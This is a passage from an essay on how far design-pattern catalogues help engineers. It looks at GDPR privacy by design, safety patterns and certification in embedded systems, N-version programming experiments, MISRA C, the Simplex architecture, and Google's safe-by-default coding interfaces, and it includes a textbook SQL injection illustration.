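The most common problem was that developers couldn't tell whether they had handled privacy correctly, and patterns in their usual form don't address it. One participant wanted someone to formalise the process so that developers could know they were doing it right. Senarath and Arachchilage therefore recommend that privacy guidelines include steps for evaluation, but a standard pattern ends with consequences and known uses. Location Granularity, for example, has no test for whether a town is coarse enough for the rain app.

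No group in the study used patterns, so the study cannot show that patterns would have improved the designs. It does show that telling these developers to protect privacy was not enough, even without pressure from a manager or a deadline.

### What regulators have asked for

When regulators punish a bad design, they could show developers what a good one looks like by explaining what would have been acceptable. Michelakaki and Barros Vale looked for such guidance in the enforcement record up to March 2023. They found more than 150 decisions by European regulators that mention Article 25, and analysed 82 of them along with ten court rulings. They chose the cases they considered most important, so the sample is not typical of everyday enforcement.

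Most regulators avoided specifying what measures would have been appropriate or what role privacy-enhancing technologies, such as computing on encrypted data, should play. Their decisions do establish some general expectations. Companies must have measures in place before they start using the data, and those measures must actually prevent harm. Staff training and frequent tests for weaknesses count as much as technical measures such as encryption. Companies must also supervise their contractors, and in one Polish case a failure to audit a contractor was itself a breach.

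Regulators disagree about when to enforce Article 25. Some have found breaches before a company had processed any data, while others hesitate to do so if the incident was isolated or the company had broken no other principle. Their decisions show that training, testing and supervision matter, but contain few designs an engineer could copy.

Outside enforcement, regulators give more concrete advice, and some of it looks like a catalogue. The EDPB's guidelines list design elements for each legal principle, including ten for data minimisation, followed by worked examples. In one, a bookshop starts selling online with an order form that requires every customer's date of birth, phone number and address. The owner replaces it with two forms, one for printed books and one for e-books that has no address field. Like a pattern, the example has a context, a problem and a solution, but it doesn't discuss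 drawbacks such as the extra work of maintaining two forms.

The Spanish regulator, the AEPD, went further by adopting Hoepman's strategies and tactics in its guide. In the guide, designers choose strategies while working out the concept, patterns when they design the system, and specific technologies when they build it. An annex of about 12 pages presents a selection of patterns. So at least one regulator recommends the approach by name.

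Using a recommended pattern does not guarantee compliance. The EDPB accepts that recognised standards and best practices can help a controller choose its measures, but the controller must still verify that they suit its own use of data. Michelakaki and Barros Vale note that a company can also meet ISO 31700, a 2023 international standard with 30 privacy requirements for consumer products, and still break the law. An approved certificate can form part of a company's proof under Article 25, but it is not sufficient on its own.

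### Missing patterns or missing reasons

Privacy patterns may have had little effect because developers lack suitable ones, or because developers have neither a reason nor the authority to use them. Researchers should write better patterns if the first explanation is right, but developers will not read them if the second is.

The health-service experiment gives some support to the first explanation. The developers had a clear instruction and no manager, yet a third of them could not connect privacy principles with techniques. Senarath and Arachchilage noticed that developers who already knew the privacy practices produced better designs, although people who seek out privacy training may care more about the subject. Gaps in the catalogue also fit this explanation, since half of the designs had no time limit for keeping data, a topic on which Privacy Patterns offers little.

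But a missing pattern doesn't explain all the failures. Fourteen designs had no encryption, which professional programmers have surely heard of. One participant saw no harm to privacy in keeping unencrypted data in a secure database. Someone who believes that has no reason to look up encryption in a catalogue, however good the entry is.

The experiment could not test the second explanation properly, because Senarath and Arachchilage deliberately left out complaints about the workplace in order to study developers as individuals. Some participants raised them anyway. One rejected anonymous data because the client's wishes came first, and another said that a developer "just needs to get stuff out the door so they can eat". Of the 36 participants, 30 saw privacy as a non-functional requirement, a quality of the system rather than one of its functions, and thought the functions should come first.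 Senarath and Arachchilage cite earlier research in which an organisation's culture and policies could either encourage developers to consider privacy or discourage them.

Article 25 offers a rough test, on a larger scale, of whether the lack of a reason was the only obstacle. Its legal duty, backed by fines, should have removed much of that obstacle, but *SoK* (2025), a review of support for developers, reports that they still struggle with privacy, often know little about it and give it low priority. The review also identifies a lack of practical, developer-friendly methods as a cause, so it gives some support to both explanations.

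The duty may also be too weak or too remote to motivate engineers much. Even before it took effect, a legal analysis, *Data Protection by Design and by Default*, predicted that poor incentives and other flaws would limit Article 25's influence on how people develop systems. The law firm CMS (2026) had recorded 2,685 fines under the GDPR by March 2026, 440 more than a year earlier, but these cover every kind of breach and organisation. A particular company is unlikely to be fined for poor design in a given year. Any such fine falls on the controller, and the duty doesn't directly bind firms that only write software for others, or individual programmers.

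Both explanations are probably right, but they apply at different points. Someone with authority has to decide that privacy is worth some lost income or a later launch before a pattern can help the developer carry out that decision. In the health-service task, a good pattern could have shown participants how to replace patients' names with codes before sending records to an insurer. But in most companies the programmer doesn't get to decide whether to send the records at all, because that is a business decision.

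## Safety patterns in embedded systems and the role of certification

Article 25 of the GDPR obliges companies to design for privacy, but regulators usually look at a design only after something has gone wrong. Companies that build embedded safety systems, such as railway signals, flight controls and medical pumps, often have to convince an independent assessor that a product is safe before it goes into service. Their engineers also have pattern catalogues, so this field may show whether catalogues work better when engineers have to justify their designs.

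Bruce Powel Douglass, a specialist in real-time software, published some of the early safety patterns for embedded systems around 2000. *Design Patterns for Safety-Critical Embedded Systems* (Armoush, 2010) contains 15 patterns: eight for hardware, five for software and two that combine them. Each entry estimates the pattern's effect on safety, reliability, cost, running time and ease of modification, and decision trees help the reader choose one. Most security catalogues give less help with choosing, but Armoush tested the patterns by simulation, not with engineers. In *Security Analysis of Safety Patterns*, Preschern, Kajtazovic and Kreiner (2013) worked out how an attacker could defeat each pattern in a catalogue they had compiled earlier.

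Armoush notes that most of these patterns describe well-known methods. Engineers used watchdogs and voting long before anybody put them in a catalogue.

### How four common patterns work

A watchdog timer guards against a program that hangs. The timer counts down from, for example, 50 milliseconds, and the program restarts the countdown whenever it finishes a round of work, which might take 10 milliseconds. If the program gets stuck, the countdown reaches zero and the timer reboots the computer or puts the machine into a safe state. A watchdog doesn't detect wrong answers. Programmers can also disable it by accident, for instance by putting the restart command in a routine that runs on its own schedule and continues while the main program is stuck.

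In a two-channel design, two computers calculate the same result and the system stops if their results differ. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* describes two examples. The flap and slat controls of the Airbus A310 run two different programs on separate processors, and the system disconnects itself after a short delay if their outputs differ by more than a set amount. The crew can still land using backup procedures. On Swedish railways around Gothenburg, signals turn red if the two programs' outputs differ. The design depends on having a safe state to fall back on, such as a train stopped at a red light. Aircraft engines have no such state in mid-flight.

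Triple redundancy with voting keeps a system running after a fault in one channel. Three channels calculate the answer, and a voter passes on any result that at least two agree on. Armoush warns that the voter and any shared sensor can each bring down the whole system, so designers keep the voter very simple or use three voters. Each unit costs about three times as much to make as a single channel.

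The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in 2001, lets a complex controller run a machine under the supervision of a simple one. The complex controller performs better, but nobody can prove that it is safe. A monitor repeatedly checks whether the machine is in a state from which the simple controller could still recover. If the machine is about to leave that set of states, the monitor gives control to the simple controller, and it may return control once the danger has passed. A monitor that waits until the complex controller has visibly failed may act too late for the simple controller to recover.

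### What voting assumes

A voter helps only if the channels rarely fail together. Suppose each channel gives a wrong answer with probability 0.001 each time the system uses it, and the failures are independent, so that a failure in one channel doesn't make a failure in another more likely. The voter goes wrong if any two channels fail, which can happen in three ways, or if all three do:

3 × 0.001² × 0.999 + 0.001³ ≈ 0.000003,

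or about 3 times in a million. This is slightly pessimistic, because two faulty channels may give different wrong answers.

Now suppose that one failure in ten has a cause that affects all three channels, such as a mistake in their shared program. The voter can't catch these failures, because the channels agree on the wrong answer. They occur with probability 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001. The other failures remain independent, at 0.0009 per channel, and add about 3 × 0.0009² ≈ 0.0000024. The total is about 0.0001, or once in 10,000 uses, which is 34 times as often as before. Adding a fourth or fifth channel would hardly help, because the shared failures would remain.

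The table applies the same assumptions to the other designs.

| Design | Wrong output if failures are independent | Wrong output if 10% of failures are shared | Stops because of disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| One channel | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | None |
| Two channels that stop on disagreement | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | About 2 in 1,000 |
| Three channels with voting | 3 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | None |

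The two-channel design is the safer of the two redundant designs if failures are independent, but it stops about twice as often as a single channel would fail. With shared failures, both designs are only ten times as safe as one channel.

The improvement formula in Armoush's entry for triple redundancy assumes that the channels fail independently. For channels that work 99.9% of the time, it predicts that triple redundancy will remove 99.7% of failures, but if the channels shared 10% of their failures, the figure would be 90%. Armoush warns under the pattern's side effects that identical channels contain the same design faults, so a reader who uses the formula and skips that section will overestimate the benefit.

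### Separately written programs that fail together

In N-version programming, separate teams write each channel's program from the same specification to try to avoid shared mistakes. Armoush puts the development cost of three different channels at three times that of one.

In 1984, Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs for the same task fail independently, and they published the results in a journal in 1986. At two American universities, 27 students each wrote a program that decides from simulated radar readings whether to launch an interceptor missile. The researchers told them not to discuss the work with one another. Every program had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers ran it on a million more and compared its output with that of a heavily tested reference program.

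Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 gave correct results in more than 99.9% of the tests. But in 1,255 tests, at least two programs failed on the same input. If failures had been independent, there would have been about 127 such tests, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post that reworks the figures. In two tests, eight programs failed together.

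The students made similar mistakes in the same difficult places. For example, a program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle at one of them. The points are in line if the angle is 180 degrees or zero, but more than one student forgot the zero case. Knight and Leveson blamed gaps in the students' knowledge of geometry and numerical analysis, not the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to clean up. The student with the most experience of real-time programming also made mistakes that others shared.

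Proponents of N-version programming attacked Knight and Leveson's experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of these critics of misdescribing it. The experiment used one problem and programs of at most about 1,000 lines. They had concluded only that separately written versions may be less reliable together than the theory predicts, not that the method is useless.

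In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents that write software with little step-by-step instruction. They tried 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 tests. On a million further inputs, at least two programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if their failures were independent. Changing the language or the agent did not eliminate these shared failures. Many programs made the same mistake, calculating the circle that passes through three points when the task required the smallest circle that contains them.

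Ron and colleagues nevertheless recommend the method, because voting among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million. This gain came largely from outvoting a single bad program, whose 10,469 failures were more than half of the total. But 5,452 of the 17,296 possible trios still failed on some inputs, about 416 times on average, close to the maximum of 419 for any trio. Voting therefore removed nearly all the failures caused by isolated mistakes but hardly any of those caused by the mistake that programs shared.

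### Integrity levels and the assessor

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic safety systems, and ISO 26262 is its counterpart for road vehicles. Both require developers to analyse the hazards and then assign each safety function a level that reflects the risk. IEC 61508 calls these safety integrity levels (SILs) and numbers them from 1 to 4, with 4 the strictest. ISO 26262 uses the letters A to D. For each level, IEC 61508 grades techniques as highly recommended, recommended, neutral or not recommended.

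Armoush converted these grades into scores from 0 (not recommended) to 3 (highly recommended) and averaged them to rate whole patterns. Triple redundancy with voting combines two techniques:

| | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing by redundant hardware | Recommended (2) | Recommended (2) | Recommended (2) | Recommended (2) |
| Fault detection, here the voter | Neutral (1) | Recommended (2) | Highly recommended (3) | Highly recommended (3) |
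| Armoush's rating for the pattern | Weakly recommended (1.5) | Recommended (2) | Moderately recommended (2.5) | Moderately recommended (2.5) |

The ratings help a designer narrow the choice, but they come from Armoush, not the standard. Averaging can also hide a serious objection. A pattern that combined a highly recommended technique with one the standard advises against would score 1.5 and be rated weakly recommended. Armoush also stresses that using the recommended techniques does not guarantee the required level of safety, because the standard covers a product's whole life, from planning to retirement.

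Under IEC 61508, developers who leave out a highly recommended technique should explain why. An assessor can therefore ask how the system detects a failed sensor, what happens when the program hangs, and what evidence supports the answers. A designer who can point to a watchdog or a second channel can answer much more easily than one who has invented something new. Certification thus helps with several of the steps between a catalogue and a safer system. The standard lists techniques that a designer might not have thought of, the integrity level narrows the choice, and the assessor may notice a technique that the designer has applied badly. No assessor checks how designers apply a voluntary catalogue of login or privacy patterns.

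Some safety patterns can also reduce development costs. *SafeDSE* (Bahrami and Attarzadeh-Niaki, 2026) cites experts who say that moving a function from SIL 2 to SIL 3 may double its development cost. IEC 61508 also requires developers to build all the software in a system to the highest level that any part of it needs, unless they can show that the parts are independent. Developers can save money with the doer/checker pattern, in which a small program checks a larger one and stops it if necessary. If the two are independent, only the checker has to meet the higher level.

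The saving depends on details that a catalogue leaves open. Bahrami and Attarzadeh-Niaki note that a checker on the same processor core as the program it checks can catch certain design faults but not a random fault in the core itself. Catching those requires another core, which costs more and can slow the system down. An engineer can therefore follow a catalogue's doer/checker diagram, put both programs on one core, and still lack protection against random faults in that core. Bahrami and Attarzadeh-Niaki wrote software that chooses the patterns, the cores and the timetable together, and compared it with rules that choose the patterns first. On nine test problems, under cautious assumptions about cost, each of these rules at least once either failed to find a workable design or produced a costlier one than the software did.

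Certification creates demand for techniques, but not necessarily for catalogues. An assessor will accept a watchdog whether the engineer learned about it from Armoush's catalogue or from a colleague. *Design Patterns to the rescue*, by Khalil at the car-parts maker Continental, reports that engineers commonly reuse proven safety solutions but mostly do so ad hoc. According to *A Model-based System Engineering Plugin for Safety Architecture Pattern Synthesis*, by Dantas, Munaro and colleagues, a safety expert usually decides by hand which pattern to use and where. Safety patterns are therefore widely used, but mainly by specialists, so their success is little evidence of whether a catalogue can replace a specialist.

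### Safety cases and the Nimrod accident

Besides a sound design, developers in many industries have to produce a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Tim Kelly and John McDermid proposed in 1997 that engineers reuse such arguments as patterns, and work on safety cases for AI, such as *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), still cites their paper. A typical pattern argues that a system is safe because its developers have dealt with every hazard they identified. It has one branch per hazard, and the developer fills in the hazards and the evidence. The pattern can't supply the list of hazards, so the argument is weaker if the developer misses any.

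Engineers often draw these arguments in Goal Structuring Notation, a diagram format that Kelly helped develop. A main claim branches into smaller claims until each branch ends in evidence, and a symbol marks any claim that still lacks support. Preschern and colleagues drew such a diagram for each of their patterns, showing the attacks that a designer has to rule out.

Preschern and colleagues tried one of their patterns on a device that protects an electrical substation from excess voltage. It has two processors running different software, and a separate chip switches to the backup if the main processor fails its self-test. Both processors also accept software updates through the local network, so an attacker who could install a malicious update might take over both despite their different software. The team added a check on the integrity of updates and moved the sensors to a separate network.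 The example shows that the method can reveal a shared weakness, though the people applying it had also written the patterns.

Software can fill in part of a safety argument. In the arguments that Bahrami and Attarzadeh-Niaki's tool generated, between 49% and 62% of the end points cited an automatic check, and people have to support the rest in other ways. The tool does not produce an argument if any end point lacks support.

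Nobody seems to have run an experiment in which some safety engineers wrote safety cases with argument patterns, others wrote them without, and independent assessors looked for errors in both sets. The assessors would need to count missed hazards as well as judge clarity, because a pattern could make an incomplete argument look finished.

A safety case can become paperwork even when no patterns are used. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, probably because fuel reached a hot pipe. All 14 people on board died. The aircraft's recent safety case should have identified this danger. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the people who prepared and approved the safety case had treated it as paperwork because they assumed that the Nimrod was "safe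 anyway" after decades of flying. The contractor had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified. Haddon-Cave recommended shorter safety cases that concentrate on the main risks.

Assessors can therefore give developers a reason to produce a document even if it doesn't make the system safer. Catalogues have a similar weakness, because a good template makes the document easier to produce. A customer and an independent adviser were supposed to review the Nimrod's safety case, but neither stopped it. One accident can't show how common this is, and there is no count of the accidents that other safety cases have prevented.

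### Does compliance reduce faults?

Certified systems go through hazard analysis, extra testing and outside review as well as using patterns, so their safety records can't show how much the patterns contribute. No study seems to have separated the effect of patterns from that of the other measures. Dangerous failures are also so rare that it would take many years to record enough of them to compare companies.

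The closest evidence concerns MISRA C, a set of rules for writing safer C programs that a group of car-industry companies published in 1998. It is now used well beyond the car industry. MISRA C is a coding standard, but like a pattern catalogue, it turns expert opinion into advice for other engineers. Software can check most of its rules automatically.

Boogerd and Moonen (*Assessing the Value of Coding Standards*, 2008) studied the driver software for a small TV receiver that plugs into a phone. Its programmers had written about 91,000 lines of C without following a coding standard. Boogerd and Moonen ran a checking tool on 214 versions and recorded whether each line that broke a rule was later part of a fix for a fault. The programmers had broken 72 of the 141 rules. In each of the three groups into which the researchers sorted the rules, only 3% to 7% of violations were on lines involved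 in a fix. The figure for all lines in the project's history was 17%, so picking lines at random would have been a better way to find faults.

Boogerd and Moonen report that 9 of the 72 rules beat random choice and that 29 never pointed to a fault. Both counts are less certain than they look. Four of the nine successful rules had only two violations each, one of them on a line that was part of a fix. Two lines picked at random would do at least as well with probability

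1 − 0.83² ≈ 0.31.

Of the 29 unsuccessful rules, 24 had 16 violations or fewer, so chance could explain why none of them hit a fault. The low overall hit rate is more reliable because it is based on thousands of violations.

Correcting a harmless violation can introduce a new fault, as any change can. Boogerd and Moonen cite an older study in which 15% of corrections did so. At that rate, enforcing 61 of the 72 rules would have been more likely to add faults than remove them, so full compliance might have made this software worse.

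Boogerd and Moonen (2009), in *Evaluating the Relation Between Coding Standard Violations and Faults*, repeated their earlier study on a larger TV component from the same company. They found that 10 of the 88 rules that programmers had broken predicted faults. Only one of these, on declarations, had also done so in the first study. They recommend that a project start with a few rules and add others that prove useful.

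The studies tested the 2004 edition of MISRA C, which has since been replaced, on consumer electronics software that was not safety-critical. They counted ordinary faults and could not count those that programmers avoided by following the rules from the start. Still, MISRA C had become a widely adopted industrial standard with very little evidence about which of its rules prevent faults, and pressure to comply can spread useless advice as easily as good advice.

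### Patterns for systems that learn

Neural networks make shared failures worse. Networks trained on similar data tend to make similar mistakes, so three of them may agree on a wrong answer. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) gives this as a reason to combine different kinds of algorithm or sensor instead of running copies of the same one. Much recent work uses the Simplex architecture because its simple controller doesn't need machine learning.

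In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) put a neural network controller and a simpler backup controller on one chip. The neural network runs under Linux, while the monitor and the simple controller run under a small operating system with predictable timing. Another layer of software isolates the two sides, so an attack or a delay on the Linux side should not disable the safety functions. If the network's output arrives too late, the simple controller takes over.

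The researchers tested the design on two machines. One was a pendulum that a motor keeps balanced upright. Its physics are simple enough for them to calculate the region from which the simple controller can always recover, and the monitor switches to it at the edge of that region. The other was a small wheeled rover with a camera and a laser scanner. They could not write equations for everything the rover might meet, so they gave its monitor a safety envelope that limits speed and distance to obstacles. In both cases the backup prevented faults caused by the neural network. The designers ran these tests themselves, and the rover's limits rest on their judgement rather than a proof like the pendulum's.

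The monitor also needs reliable information. A sensor measures a pendulum's angle, but a self-driving car may rely on a neural network to detect pedestrians. If the network misses a pedestrian, a monitor that uses the same network's output will miss the pedestrian too. *Synergistic Simplex* and its predecessor, Perception Simplex, therefore apply the pattern to perception as well as steering and braking.

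*GURU* (2026), which proposes a system of AI agents for engineering work, describes aviation guidance that requires independent verification of learned components. According to the same paper, the US nuclear regulator expects physics-based rather than learned models in safety-related roles. *GURU* applies the Simplex idea at several levels: AI agents propose actions, a rules engine accepts or rejects them, and conventional, validated software takes over when an action is rejected.

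All of these designs need a simple program that can recognise danger and another that can do the job safely, if less well. For a rover, slowing down or stopping is usually good enough. If the learned component does something no simple program can do or check, such as summarising a medical record, an engineer would have to find a different backup.

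## Building the knowledge into tools and defaults

A catalogue can help only engineers who open it. The main alternative is for an expert to build the solution into something engineers use anyway, such as a programming language, a library or an automatic check. A tool has a secure default if it does the safe thing unless somebody deliberately turns that behaviour off. As the BSIMM survey showed, companies have adopted automatic checks far more readily than patterns.

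### SQL injection as a pattern and as an interface

Many websites keep their data in a database and send it commands in the language SQL. If a program pastes text from a user into a command, an attacker can type text that changes the command's meaning. This is called SQL injection. Google gives an example in its book *Building Secure and Reliable Systems*. A user who has forgotten a password receives a secret code, and the website stores a new password for whoever holds that code. The program builds the command by joining pieces of text:

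```
UPDATE users SET pw_hash = '[new password]' WHERE reset_token = '[code]'
```

Instead of a code, an attacker enters `' or username='admin`. The database then receives this:

```
UPDATE users SET pw_hash = '[new password]' WHERE reset_token = '' or username='admin'
```

The attacker's first quotation mark closes the space meant for the code, so the database treats the rest as part of the command. The altered command sets the administrator's password to one the attacker chose.

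Written as a pattern, the usual remedy would look roughly like this.

> *Name.* Bound Parameters. *Context.* A program sends a database commands that depend on what users type. *Problem.* The database can't distinguish the parts of a command the programmer wrote from the parts a user supplied. *Competing pressures.* Building the command by joining pieces of text is quick and works in every test with ordinary input. *Solution.* Write the command with placeholders and pass the users' values to the database separately. *Consequences.* The database treats an attacker's quotation mark as an ordinary character in a value. A placeholder can stand for a value but not for a column name, so a page that lets users choose how to sort a table needs a further safeguard. *Known uses.* All the major database systems support placeholders.

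The advice is sound and most web programmers have heard it, but they have to remember it for every query, and one lapse can expose the whole database. Google argues that a written guideline does not scale, because the company would have to teach the rule to every developer and reviewers would have to check every query. A reviewer may also have to trace text back through several functions to tell whether it came from a user.

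*Safe Coding* (Kern, 2025) describes the interface that Google's engineers use instead. It accepts commands only as a special type of data called TrustedSqlString, which can be created only from text that a programmer typed into the program's source code. A user's input is not in the source code, so the developer has to pass it through a placeholder. If the developer tries to paste it into the command, the compiler (the software that turns source code into a runnable program) reports an error and the program does not build.

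The designers had to narrow the rule to make this work. The original rule required commands to be "safely constructed", which is too vague for a machine to check, and a piece of text has no record of where it came from. A compiler can enforce the narrower rule that every piece of a command come from the source code, although this also excludes some harmless commands.

Some programs need unrestricted commands, such as a data-analysis tool that lets customers write their own SQL. Google's developers can use a separate, unsafe interface for these if a security engineer approves. Only a small fraction of queries need it. One engineer, working part-time in rotation, reviews these and similar requests for hundreds to thousands of developers. If several teams ask for the same exception, the designers can extend the safe interface to cover it.

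A determined programmer could still get around the rule by looking up each character of a user's input in a list of permitted characters and building a "trusted" command from them. Kern reports that this hardly matters at Google, where the aim is to prevent mistakes, not to stop a malicious colleague.

### Results at Google

Google began work on the safe database interface in 2013. In a 2024 overview of its security practices, Google reports that it had since seen no SQL injection vulnerabilities in the hundreds of applications that use its main databases through the shared code. Kern reports the same result in 2025.

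Google took a similar approach to cross-site scripting (XSS), in which an attacker gets a script to run in another user's browser, for example by typing it into an address field whose contents the website later displays. Web pages have nothing equivalent to placeholders, so Google's frameworks use a different data type for each part of a page and neutralise any text that doesn't belong there. The conference paper *If It's Not Secure, It Should Not Compile* (Bangert, 2021) describes this approach.

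Hundreds of complex applications built on these frameworks have together averaged less than one XSS report a year. Google Photos, which used them from the start, has had none. In Google's core products, many of them older, XSS vulnerabilities fell by 90% over a decade. An earlier comparison found that applications in one framework with the safe types had about a hundredth as many reported XSS vulnerabilities as applications without them, and careful code review had not eliminated the difference.

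Other defences improved over the same period. Browsers gained security features that block many injected scripts even when a page contains a mistake, and Google switched these on for new applications and added them to old ones. The 90% fall therefore had several causes, and Google does not say how much each contributed. The hundredfold difference is also hard to attribute to the framework alone, because applications built on a newer framework may also differ in age, purpose and staff.

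The SQL result is stronger evidence, because the interface blocks the mistake and the count fell to zero. The count depends on what people report, but Google pays outsiders to find vulnerabilities, so people have probably been looking for them. All these figures come from Google, though, and Kern helped design the approach.

Other companies may find the results hard to repeat. Most of Google's code is in one repository with shared build tools, so a central team can ban an unsafe interface for everyone. The team also has to offer safe interfaces for nearly everything developers want to do, or they will keep asking for exceptions. A firm with thirty developers cannot do this alone, but it can choose a framework whose makers have done it.

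### Android's move to memory-safe languages

A memory-safety vulnerability is a mistake that lets a program read or write memory it should not touch, for example by going past the end of a list. C and C++ rely on the programmer to avoid such mistakes, while Java, Kotlin and Rust prevent most of them automatically. Rust does many of its checks while compiling, so it is fast enough for the parts of an operating system where Java is too slow. It allows risky operations only in code marked "unsafe".

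Around 2019 the Android team began to favour memory-safe languages for new code. In 2019, memory-safety problems made up 76% of Android's vulnerabilities. By 2024 the share was 24%, and *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that it fell below 20% for the first time in 2025.

A share can also fall because other vulnerabilities become more common. For every 100 vulnerabilities of other kinds, Android had

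76 / 24 × 100 ≈ 317

memory-safety vulnerabilities in 2019, about 32 in 2024 and fewer than 25 in 2025. Unless other kinds of vulnerability increased more than tenfold, the number of memory-safety vulnerabilities must have fallen too. TechRadar's *Google says Rust is the key to cutting Android vulnerabilities*, an article on an earlier post by Vander Stoep, does report a significant drop in the number of severe ones over three years.

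Android's developers have been adding less new C++ each year, and in the first three quarters of 2025 they added slightly more Rust than C++. They also relied on static analysis (software that searches code for mistakes), on isolating programs from one another, and on Scudo, which allocates memory in a way that makes many errors harmless. Most of the existing code was still in C and C++ while the share was falling. Kern concludes that prevention works best where developers are actively writing code. The share probably also fell because people found and fixed faults in the old code.

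Vulnerability density gives a more direct comparison. Vander Stoep puts it at about 1,000 per million lines for Android's C and C++ code. In roughly five million lines of Rust, the team had found one potential vulnerability, or 0.2 per million lines. A count of one is imprecise, but even at the upper end of the 95% confidence interval, an expected count of five or six, the density would be about 1.1 per million lines, some 900 times lower than for C and C++. The comparison is somewhat biased in Rust's favour, because the C and C++ figure is historical and researchers have had less time to find faults in the newer Rust code.

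The one potential vulnerability was in an unsafe section of CrabbyAVIF, a program that decodes images. According to The Hacker News (2025), it could have let an attacker run code on a phone remotely. The team fixed it before any public release, and Scudo would have made it impossible to exploit on phones that use it, though not all do. About 4% of Android's Rust code, some 200,000 lines, is in unsafe sections. If those lines were as faulty as C and C++, they should have contained about 200 vulnerabilities instead of one. Vander Stoep suggests three likely reasons for the low number. Most of Rust's checks still apply in unsafe sections, programmers wrap the risky code so that they can judge its safety without studying the whole program, and these sections get extra scrutiny.

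Rust also seems to have saved time. Changes in Rust spent about 25% less time in review than changes in C++, and developers had to withdraw medium and large ones about a quarter as often. Both groups were mostly Google engineers, and many people worked in both languages. But the tasks weren't assigned at random, and developers may have used Rust more for new components, which are often easier to change than old ones. If the saving is real, it removes the common objection that security measures slow developers down, whereas reading a catalogue always takes extra time.

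### Where programmers find advice

Most developers can't rely on a central team like Google's and look up solutions themselves. *You Get Where You're Looking for* (Acar, Backes and colleagues, 2016) tested how the source they use affects the security of their code. In a magazine article about the work, Acar, Backes and colleagues (2017) also report a survey of 295 Android developers. Most of those who had looked up encryption or secure connections had treated the topic like any other programming problem. Search engines and the programming question-and-answer site Stack Overflow were popular sources.

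The researchers recruited 54 people with Android experience, most of them students, and gave each person four programming tasks, allowing 20 to 30 minutes per task. The instructions did not mention security. Every task had at least one secure and one insecure solution that worked. For example, a button that calls customer support can open the phone's dialling screen, which needs no special permission, or place the call itself, which does. The researchers had checked that every source contained a secure solution to every task.

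Each group could use only one kind of source, except for one group with a free choice, and attempted about 54 tasks in all.

| Permitted source | Working solutions | Secure as well | Share of working solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow | 35 | 18 | 51% |
| Free choice | 29 | 19 | 66% |
| Two books on Android | 37 | 27 | 73% |
| Official documentation | 21 | 18 | 86% |

Acar and colleagues stress the last column, where the official documentation and the books did significantly better than Stack Overflow. But the official documentation and Stack Overflow each led to 18 secure solutions. The documentation looks safer because its users often failed to finish, so they produced only 3 insecure solutions, compared with 17 from Stack Overflow users. In a real job, they would have had to find an answer somewhere. Participants with a free choice often read the official documentation first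 and then, as time ran out, pasted code from Stack Overflow. Of the 20 relevant Stack Overflow pages with ready-made code, 10 had only insecure examples.

The two books are the closest thing here to a pattern catalogue, since experts had selected and explained the material. Their readers produced 50% more secure solutions than the other groups. But only one participant who could choose any source opened a book, and those who had to use books found them the hardest source to use and missed having code to copy. Some participants with the books or the documentation could explain the secure approach correctly but couldn't turn it into a program. Designers had the same trouble in studies of ordinary design patterns.

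Few participants were looking for security advice, and only four used the words "secure" or "security" in a search. The 14 professional programmers completed slightly more tasks than the others but were no better at security. On average, 69% of their working solutions were secure, compared with 66% for the other participants. A catalogue of security patterns would not have reached people who did not realise they had a security problem.

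In *Developers Deserve Security Warnings, Too*, Gorski, Lo Iacono and colleagues (2018) tried putting the advice where such people would see it. They changed PyCrypto, a Python encryption library, to display a warning whenever a program used an outdated method. The warning identified the problem and the line of code responsible, explained the risk, provided secure code to copy and described how to turn the warning off.

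The 53 participants were mostly professionals, with 16 years of programming experience on average. They had to encrypt a message and store an encryption key for an imaginary app whose users might have their devices seized and hacked. Some used the modified library, which gave warnings, and others used the original. Both groups could read the usual documentation. With warnings, 50.7% of the solutions were secure, against 26.9% without them. Programmers fixed 8 of the 11 insecure solutions that triggered a warning. In the group without warnings, only 1 of 22 comparable solutions ended up secure.

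Many participants dropped out, so the two groups may not have been comparable. Of the 115 who started with the modified library, 90 gave up, compared with 34 of the 62 who started with the original. Only five of the 90 had seen a warning, so the warnings did not drive many away. People who persist with an unpaid programming exercise are also probably more diligent than most. The experiment measured only a first encounter with the warnings, and programmers who see them every day may learn to ignore them.

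The warnings applied to only 24 of the 44 insecure solutions in the two groups. They covered outdated encryption methods but not other mistakes, such as starting every encryption from the same value, which weakens it. Of the 11 programmers who saw the warning, three still submitted insecure solutions. An interface that rejects outdated methods would have stopped all 11 from using them, but it would also block a program that has to read old files.

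Other researchers have since looked for better wording and better places for such advice. Gorski, Acar and colleagues (2020), in *Listen to Developers!*, asked 25 professional developers in focus groups what a useful warning should contain. Fischer, Stachelscheid and Grossklags (2021), in *The Effect of Google Search on Software Security*, considered reordering search results to steer programmers towards secure code, which would help even programmers who were not thinking about security.

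### What a tool cannot recognise

A default works if a program can distinguish safe actions from unsafe ones. Software can check whether a piece of text came from the source code, or whether a program uses an encryption method that is on a list of outdated ones, but it can't decide whether a bank's customer should be allowed to see a particular account.

Google's book calls access control a tricky problem because the right rules often depend on the application. A framework can require developers to state who may use each function. But if a developer states that any logged-in customer may open an account statement by entering the account number, the program passes the check and every customer can read everyone else's statements. The right rule might allow access to the account holder, a parent if the holder is a child, and some of the bank's staff. A library that could express every such rule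 would be about as complicated as a programming language, and as hard to analyse.

| Possible mistake | What a tool can check | What remains for the developer |
|---|---|---|
| User input in a database command | Whether the command's text comes from the source code | Justify any exception |
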